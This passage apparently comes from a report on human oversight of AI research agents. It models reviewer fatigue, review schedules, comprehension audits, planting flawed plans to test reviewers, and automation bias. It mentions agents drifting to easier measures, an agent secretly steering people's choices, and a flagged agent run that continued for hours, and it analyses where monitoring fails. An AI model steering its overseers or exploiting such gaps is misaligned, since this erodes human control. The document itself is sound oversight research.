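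### Models of a reviewer who tires

In the calculations so far, the reviewer mainly runs out of time. Computer scientists have built models in which people instead become less accurate with each case they handle.

One of these comes from research on "learning to defer", in which an AI system decides which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a person. Most such systems assume that the person is equally accurate all day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a system called FALCON that replaces this assumption with a curve. As a person warms up, their accuracy rises from a starting level w₀ to a peak. It then falls along an S-shaped curve towards a base level:

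accuracy after n cases = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀)(n / n_peak)² up to the peak

accuracy after n cases = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp[k(n − n_mid)]) after it

Here n_peak is the number of cases at which accuracy is highest, n_mid is the number at which it falls fastest, and k sets how sharply it falls. In one example, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% a twentieth of the way through the session, and then drops towards 70%. Only cases that reach the person count towards fatigue. The person doesn't recover during a session but starts fresh in the next one, as if after a night's sleep.

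FALCON learns to save human decisions for the cases where they are most useful, and it did better than four other methods on four sets of images. Mixing human and AI decisions was more accurate than using either alone when the simulated people tired, but not when they stayed accurate throughout.

For the paper's section on "real-world human studies", Zhang and colleagues simulated the experts instead of recruiting people. They took a curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings without any warm-up, and applied the same decline to simulated experts reading images of colon tissue. FALCON again did better than the other methods, which shows that it can cope with a decline once measured in radiologists but doesn't test whether people follow the curve. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation relies on simulated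 performance. The much larger English study found no such decline.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick later looked for such declines in real records from 2,571 online workers, who had each labeled 200 pictures of everyday things such as cats and trucks (*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, 2026). Only 18 of them, or 0.7%, lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their session. The declines also followed different patterns. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then deteriorated sharply, while another's accuracy dropped to about 15% for a short stretch and recovered completely.

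Mou and colleagues also used the warm-up-and-decline curve in one of their simulations, but called it a stylized test case that they hadn't fitted to anyone. Work that is harder than labeling a picture of a cat might tire people more, but the records give little reason to expect every reviewer to follow the same smooth curve.

The curve matters less for direction reviews than its shape suggests, because its sessions contain 100 or 200 cases, while the busiest schedule for six programs has six reviews a day. If the numbers carried over directly, the reviewer would finish the day's reviews at about the point where warming up ends. But a direction review is far more demanding than reviewing a picture, and nobody has measured how many direction reviews it takes to tire someone.

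### Does oversight peak at a middle frequency?

The most direct argument that people can review too much comes from a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026). Turan labeled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately hard to judge, and counted 83 as dangerous because they needed a person's approval or should have been blocked. An automated guard used fixed rules and a language model to give each action a risk score. Actions above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest went ahead without review.

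The reviewer catches every dangerous action until they reach their capacity, C. After that, each further review lowers the chance of a catch by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%:

chance of a catch at review n = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

A guard that refers too few actions lets dangerous ones go ahead without review, but one that refers too many uses up the reviewer's attention on harmless actions before some of the dangerous ones arrive. For each of three reviewer capacities, Turan varied the share of actions referred and found the lowest share of danger let through.

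| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to refer | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is down to a 20% chance by the 65th review. If all 125 actions are referred, the reviewer handles the last 60 in that state.

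As Turan points out, this shape follows from the assumed fatigue curve. If the simulated reviewer never tired, they would catch every dangerous action when the guard referred everything, so the best referral rate would be 100%. The reviewer also gets no break during the 125 actions. The simulation shows what would happen if people tired in this way, but it isn't evidence that they do. The exact percentages depend on the guard too, which was poor at telling these particular actions apart.

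The calculation for the six programs reaches a similar result without assuming fatigue. Oversight is best with weekly reviews, unless shorter reviews keep most of their quality. This peak occurs because total review time is fixed and reviewers spend some of it catching up on context at every review. Both factors are easier to observe than a fatigue curve, but the peak's height and position still depend on assumed numbers.

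### Experiments with real reviewers

A search found no experiment that varied how often people review plans and measured the share of bad plans they caught. The closest studies are of people who supervise several unmanned vehicles.

In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), 29 people directed simulated vehicles that searched for and tracked targets. An automated planner kept producing new plans. At set intervals, a green light and a sound prompted the person to compare the latest plan with the current one, and they could accept, reject or try to change the new plan. Each person did three 15-minute missions, which began with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

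People found the fewest targets, and tracked them for the least time, with the most frequent prompts, which began at 30 seconds. They destroyed the most hostile targets with the middle interval, which began at 45 seconds. The area they searched didn't differ significantly between intervals.

Something other than how often people reviewed plans may explain the apparent peak at a middle frequency. People could change the interval between prompts with a dial or turn the prompts off, and they used the dial in 62% of missions. How often they opened the new plans didn't differ significantly between the three starting intervals, so reviewing more plans is unlikely to explain the poorer results at 30 seconds. The prompts may have interrupted people while they were identifying targets. Clare and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the average interval people chose and how well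 they did.

*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010), an earlier experiment with the same kind of simulation, tested three rates of replanning and found that rapid replanning could raise people's workload and worsen overall performance. According to the later study, the prompts in that experiment were fixed at the same three intervals, so people couldn't slow them down. Together, the experiments are reasonable evidence that frequent requests to look at a plan can harm the surrounding work.

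They provide much less evidence about whether people catch fewer bad plans. A mission can go badly because the operator approved a poor plan or was busy reviewing a good one when a target appeared. Someone whose main job is to review research directions doesn't have to watch vehicles at the same time, though they may well have their own research to do.

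## What keeps frequent direction reviews from becoming a formality?

The simplest way to keep direction reviews from becoming a formality is to hold fewer of them and give each one enough time. For the reviewer with six programs and 12 hours a week, reviewing each program every two weeks takes 7.5 hours a week and leaves 4.5 free. But by the earlier delay formula, a bad direction then runs for 1.5 weeks on average, compared with 0.75 weeks on a weekly schedule. The longer interval is worthwhile only if the reviewer spends the free hours on something more useful than a second routine review.

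### Extra reviews when something happens

The reviewer could use those hours for extra reviews after important events, such as a change of goal, a new way of measuring success, or a result far outside what anyone expected. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies list the decisions they reserve for people, such as whether to start a large training run, deploy a model inside the company or weaken the oversight of agents. A request to do any of these would be a good reason for a direction review.

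An extra review adds only the 1.5 hours for context, because the reviewer won't have to examine the same work again at the next scheduled review. The free time therefore covers three extra reviews a week. Suppose that triggers fire at once for a share s of bad directions, and that the reviewer catches 80% of those immediately and leaves the rest to the two-week schedule. The average delay in weeks is

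0.3s + 1.5(1 − s)

This is below 0.75 only if s is more than 62.5%. If the triggers miss more than 37.5% of bad directions, plain weekly reviews are better.

Most of the extra reviews would also find nothing. If each program takes two bad directions a year, six programs produce about one a month. With three extra reviews a week, only about one in 12 would find a bad direction, even if the triggers caught every one. After a run of false alarms, the reviewer may not look very hard at the next alarm.

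Triggers are worst at catching gradual drift. In the hypothetical program that drifted to an easier measure, a rule requiring review after any change to the test would have triggered one every week, while a rule requiring review after a change of goal would never have triggered one, because no single step looked like a change of goal. If the agents judge whether a result is surprising, a program that has gone wrong may never trigger a review. Ordinary software can instead check spending, changes of dataset, and scores outside a range the reviewer recorded at the last review.

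Between full reviews, a person can glance at each program. A test in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives some idea of how much a glance can catch. An AI reviewer checked short financial briefs on three companies, and some of the briefs contained one wrong figure. With a single lookup in the companies' accounts, the reviewer caught about a third of the errors, roughly twice as many as a random lookup would have. With nine lookups it caught them all. Evidently, a quick look at the most suspicious spot can find more problems than a random one. But this may not carry over to people reviewing research programs, since the reviewer was a model and had no history to recall before it could start.

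A light status check needs an accurate label, such as "status seen on Thursday, direction last examined on the 3rd", and it shouldn't authorize anything that the last full review didn't cover. The label stops working when managers begin to count these checks as reviews, perhaps to show a regulator that someone looks at every program twice a week.

### Comprehension audits

A schedule can give reviewers enough time, but it doesn't show whether they used it to understand the work. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, which test understanding directly. Auditors, preferably from outside the company, first learn how the company works and then follow its research. They audit some contributions at random and others because nobody seems to have looked at them closely. A contribution might be a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains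 its models, however many agents worked on it.

The auditors study the work before telling the people responsible about the audit, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody can cram. For up to about 90 minutes, those people explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and how it changed. They can use AI tools to find and display material but not to analyze it or produce answers. They need a thorough understanding of the design, the implementation and the process, and good familiarity with the results. They don't have to explain a model's inner workings better than the field can. Different people can answer different questions, but the auditors judge what those responsible understood when they approved the work, not what they have learned since.

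| Grade | When auditors give it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Someone can adequately explain every important aspect | Work continues, perhaps with recommendations |
| Conditional pass | There is a gap in a less critical part, or a key person has left | A manager must close the gap by a deadline, and the auditors check |
| Failure | There is a serious gap in an important part, or weak understanding throughout | Development stops, along with any release that depends on the work, until people fix the gap |

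A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its right to release anything and be forced to withdraw earlier releases. A team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. Individuals shouldn't be disciplined for a failure, partly because fear would tempt them to cheat.

If a share f of contributions would fail, n random audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Bodkin and colleagues give the number of audits needed:

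| Share that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits in a quarter would almost certainly find at least one failure at a company where 25% of the work fails. If only 5% fails, the chance falls to 58%. Seventeen passes in a row would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 16%, at 95% confidence. These figures hold only if failures are independent and auditors recognize a failure when they see it.

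Under the grading rules, an error of scientific judgement doesn't count as a failure of comprehension, although the auditors should mention it in their recommendations. A team can therefore pass with a poor direction. Auditors could better assess the direction by asking the lead which alternatives they considered at the last review and what result would have made them stop the program.

No frontier lab has piloted the audits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a trial of at least 22 audits over three months, with two full-time auditors. They estimate it would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the lab's, excluding setup. They acknowledge that if the trial found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too weak to detect the gaps.

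### Planting bad plans

An organization can test whether a reviewer would object to a bad plan by giving them one. Many airports test baggage screeners in a similar way with threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real bags and gives screeners feedback on their performance. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), at many airports under EU rules, screeners who catch too few of these threats must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work. At the airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of the planted threats.

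That figure probably overstates how well screeners detect real threats. When 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 planted images, they judged about a third unrealistic, for reasons such as the object sitting at an odd angle or lying where no attacker would hide it. They judged 65% unrealistic when the object was among loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it was inside a bag. Unrealistic threats are generally easier to spot. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, since those who catch more planted threats also do better in a certification test.

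Planted cases may also improve detection by making problems seem less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a T among Ls, and only 10% of the ordinary screens contained one. When the researchers added 50 planted screens with feedback, either half or all of which contained a T, students also found more of the Ts on ordinary screens. In a later experiment, students looked for a T or an O, and when only one of the letters appeared on planted screens, they got no better at finding the other. A lab that plants only leaked test answers may therefore make its reviewers better at finding leaks but hardly better at finding other problems.

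Planting bad plans can also lead reviewers to challenge more sound programs, as the earlier signal detection model illustrates. With weekly reviews of six programs, about 4% of reviews follow a new bad direction. Two planted plans a month would raise the share of bad plans to about 11%. If the reviewer adjusts their criterion to match, still treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, they catch 79% of bad directions instead of 54%, but challenge 25% of sound programs instead of 8%. The students' false alarms didn't increase, but they made very few before planting.

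Two planted plans a month are also too few to measure one reviewer's detection rate precisely. Someone who caught 12 of 24 in a year could have a true detection rate between 31% and 69%. An organization would learn more from the combined results of all its reviewers, and could still discuss individual misses.

Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the share of deliberately flawed proposals that people override. They note that outside testers have planted failures to see what AI monitors miss, but that no one has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors. Anthropic used planted commands to test people who approve single actions, but that kind of test is much easier to set up than one for reviews of research direction.

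### How to plant a flawed research plan fairly

A planted research plan needs a flaw that a careful reviewer could find and that experts agree is a flaw. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,858 test pairs for AI models, built with a method that people could adapt. Each pair starts with an experiment from a published machine-learning paper, rewritten as a proposal of about 1,000 words. An AI system chooses one flaw and then edits the proposal to include it, typically changing 2% of the text. For example, the edited version might change a second factor along with the method under test, so nobody can tell which caused the result.

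Automated checks then test whether the edit would change the experiment, whether a reader could detect the flaw from the text alone, and whether awkward wording gives it away. Finally, people with graduate training in computer science reviewed a sample, from which Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the pairs are valid. One unfair case in seven is tolerable in a benchmark, where the errors average out, but not when a person's reputation depends on the answer, so at least two experts should check every planted plan first.

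The difficulty of planted errors also needs adjusting. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was so easy that the models caught nearly everything. To make the errors harder to catch, Litvak not only changed information but also deleted some, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure.

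The most realistic flaw to plant in a direction review may be an omission. Suppose the approved plan for the weak-to-strong project had included a test on a much larger model before the agents spent another 400 hours working on the score. The planted version could leave out that test without comment and describe the remaining work in full. The reviewer could find the flaw by comparing this plan with the approved one, or by asking how the agents would know whether the method scales. It would be unfair to answer direct questions falsely, because then even a perfect reviewer would miss the omission.

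Reviewers should know that planted plans exist but not when to expect one. The organizer should reveal each one right after the decision, before agents act on the plan or another team hears about it. The organizer should also count objections to unaltered plans, since otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Even a fair test will probably overstate everyday performance because, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, people behave differently when they suspect a test.

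### Does feedback help?

Reviewers can get immediate feedback on planted plans, but rarely on real directions. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) tested feedback on students who watched for a 0 among briefly flashed Ds and backward Ds. After every block of 90 characters, some students saw their accuracy and others saw only that the block had ended. In a nine-minute task with 595 students, sensitivity fell clearly without feedback, but with feedback it was about the same in the last block as in the first. In an 18-minute version with 99 students, sensitivity fell in both groups, but less than half as much with feedback.

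A third experiment, with 281 students at a more selective university, found no benefit. Robison and colleagues then compared the students' scores on reasoning tests and found that feedback had helped the lowest scorers most and the highest scorers hardly at all. They hadn't planned this analysis, and the universities may have differed in other ways. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that accuracy scores would keep an expert research lead alert.

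Feedback may help direction reviewers more by showing them what they overlooked. Someone who learns that they overlooked a missing test can check for missing tests next time. Giving feedback only on planted plans also avoids repeatedly telling people there was nothing to find, which made people in earlier experiments less willing to report rare problems.

### How to tell whether a review was real

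Suppose two people each review 100 plans, ten of them bad, and both approve 90. The first objects to eight bad plans and two sound ones. The second objects to ten plans at random, which on average catches one bad plan and delays nine sound ones. Their approval rates are identical, but if each also received 20 planted bad plans, the first would catch about 16 and the second about two.

A target for the approval rate would make matters worse, because reviewers could meet it by requesting minor changes, such as adding error bars. Records of time spent and documents opened are a little more useful. They can show that nobody examined the program, as when a review that needs two hours took four minutes, but a reviewer can also log the full two hours without examining it.

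Reasons that a reviewer writes down before seeing the AI's recommendation are better evidence of independent judgement than reasons written afterwards. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting. To tell how much the agents influenced them, we would need to know how often people would have chosen that option anyway. If reviewers record a judgement before seeing the recommendation, an organization can see how often they change their minds afterwards and in which direction. If they always move towards the AI's view and never persuade anyone to change the plan, their approval adds little.

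The written reason should be specific to the program, such as "continue, because the gain survived on the larger model, but stop if it falls below half," rather than "good progress, continue," which would fit any program. A busy reviewer may let an AI write the reasons too, so an auditor should occasionally ask the reviewer to defend them in conversation.

An organization can also count the decisions that changed what agents did next. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes tests of an AI research process in which a person had to approve results for publication. If that person refused because of a design flaw, the researchers counted the run as a contained failure rather than a failed run. Direction reviews should also count stopping a program for a good reason as a success. But a reviewer who stopped every program would also let no failures through. To estimate how many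 sound programs its reviewers stop, an organization could randomly select a few harmless programs that they stopped and let them continue on a small budget.

### AI-written briefs

An AI-written brief could help the schedule more than any of these measures. If it cut the time needed to get context on a program from 1.5 hours to half an hour, weekly reviews of all six programs would take six hours instead of 12. Full reviews twice a week would take nine hours and reduce the average delay in catching a bad direction from 0.75 weeks to 0.38, provided the reviewer still caught 80% of bad directions.

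But a reviewer who works from the brief sees only what the brief includes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that a summary can reverse the meaning of its source by leaving things out, even if every statement in it is true. It also cites research on AI-written clinical summaries that found omissions in 3.45% of cases and invented content in 1.47%. A brief should therefore have to list failed runs, blocked work and every change to the tests since people approved the goal.

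Omissions do more harm than ordinary mistakes because they can repeat. Suppose the brief always leaves out the evidence needed to spot 1.5% of bad directions, and each of those runs for half a year before someone finds it another way. The average delay then returns to about 0.75 weeks, which cancels the whole benefit of reviewing twice as often. Many omissions do no harm, so the clinical figure isn't directly comparable, but it shows that 1.5% is a demanding standard.

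### AI pre-review and automation bias

A second AI system could criticize the plan before the person sees it, and fairly strong evidence supports this. In the study by Kim and colleagues, scientists gave GPT-5.2's criticisms a score of 60% on a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper. No human had raised about a quarter of the AI reviewers' points. In Litvak's test, the best system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors for about 30 cents a paper, and all the systems together caught 93. Newer models probably do better.

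The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged the omission. An AI pre-reviewer may therefore be poor at detecting what an AI-written brief leaves out.

Kim and colleagues also found that AI reviewers overlapped much more than people did, 21% compared with 3% by one measure. Each AI reviewer could list only five points, which may have pushed them towards the same obvious ones. Litvak's results show that several different models can still add a lot to each other, but they are a weaker substitute for a person's independent view than you would expect from their number.

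In the experiment by Ebadian and colleagues, the strongest models picked the sound proposal in about 78% of pairs, counting only answers that stayed correct when the proposals were shown in reverse order. Guessing would give 25%. The benchmark leaves out pairs that a panel of models found easy, so models should do better on typical plans. Their mistakes are still worrying because the models tended to favor flawed plans that looked more specific, more open or more conventional. One model preferred a flawed plan partly because it disclosed an information leak, even though the sound plan had no leak. Agents that learn to write persuasive plans could easily include these features.

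People then have to avoid trusting the pre-review too much. The tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it properly is called automation bias. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, cites flight-simulator studies where error rates reached about 55% even though pilots had the information they needed to catch the mistake. The article argues that people lose the skill to supervise a system when it does all the work they used to practise on. It recommends that they regularly practise without the system, just as pilots have to fly without autopilot.

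A direction reviewer could do one review in six from the logs and original plans, and open the brief only after deciding. On the weekly schedule, these reviews would use one of the six hours that the briefs save. They would keep the reviewer in practice and show what the briefs leave out, though one reviewer might need years to notice an omission that affects only 1.5% of bad directions.

### Rotation, second reviewers and accountability

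Rotating reviewers brings in people who haven't come to see the program's current direction as normal. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to rotate for a similar reason, so that new people periodically examine each team's work. But new reviewers need more time. If a first review takes ten hours instead of two, changing the reviewer of each of six programs twice a year adds 96 hours a year, or nearly two hours a week. New reviewers may also not know why people rejected an option that the agents now propose again.

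Evidence on second reviewers is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which having two people search reduced the tendency to miss rare targets, and another in which it didn't. In the six-program example, two people who each fully review every program once a week spend a total of 24 hours a week. If they miss faults independently, together they catch 96% of bad directions at each review, and the average delay is 0.54 weeks. Dividing the programs between them, as in the earlier example, takes 21 hours and reduces the average delay to 0.38 weeks.

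Dividing the work between two reviewers is therefore better for faults that either would eventually find. Having a second reviewer check the same work is worth the extra time when the first might never see the fault, or when the decision is hard to reverse. The second reviewer should write down their own view before reading the first reviewer's, or they may just agree with it.

Accountability takes less time than either. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But the effect depends on what people are accountable for. Reviewers will learn to approve if they hear complaints only about delays, or to object if they are blamed for every failed program. It seems safer to hold them responsible for how they examined the plan, because a careful reviewer can still approve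 research that fails.

### When the reviewer falls behind

None of these measures gives an overloaded reviewer enough time, so the organization also has to decide what happens to a program that nobody has examined. Suppose it wants to review each of the six programs twice a week. If programs continue unless someone stops them, the reviewer can fully examine each one weekly and let it run in between. If programs stop until someone approves the next half week of work, the reviewer can complete 12 / 1.75 = 6.9 reviews a week, enough to keep an average of 3.4 programs running.

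| | Continue unless stopped | Stop until approved |
|---|---|---|
| Programs running, on average | 6 | 3.4 |
| Programs idle, on average | 0 | 2.6 |
| Average time that a bad direction runs | 0.75 weeks | 0.38 weeks |
| Expected loss from bad directions, in reviewer-hours a week | 9 | 2.6 |

Stopping programs avoids a loss of 6.4 reviewer-hours a week but leaves 2.6 programs idle. It is worthwhile only if each idle week loses the equivalent of less than 2.5 reviewer-hours, a twentieth of the 50 assumed for a week of misdirected work. For most research, letting programs continue is therefore the better default. Stopping may be better for a program that could do serious damage, because a misdirected week may easily be more than 20 times as bad as an idle one.

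Stopping programs until they are approved also puts pressure on the reviewer. With nearly half the programs waiting, colleagues will ask for quick approvals, and if the reviewer gives them, programs will in effect continue by default, even though each approval is signed. Pistillo and colleagues expect this pressure to grow, because the faster the rest of the research runs, the more a company loses by waiting for a person.

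Letting programs continue is safe only if people can stop them quickly. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run went on for another two and a half hours. Pistillo and colleagues also consider an incident that sets off 5,000 flags at once. People at Anthropic review about 50 transcripts each week, and at that rate the backlog would take almost two years to clear. Reviewers would presumably work faster in an emergency, but the agents would still be running during the review.

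Approvals with an expiry date avoid some of the problems of both defaults. A program could continue for up to three weeks after its last full review and would then have to stop. Anything hard to reverse, such as a large training run, would need separate approval. No program has to wait while the reviewer keeps up, and if the reviewer falls behind, the programs that have gone longest without a review stop first. The rule works only if renewing an approval requires a full review, since a busy reviewer could otherwise extend all six without examining them.
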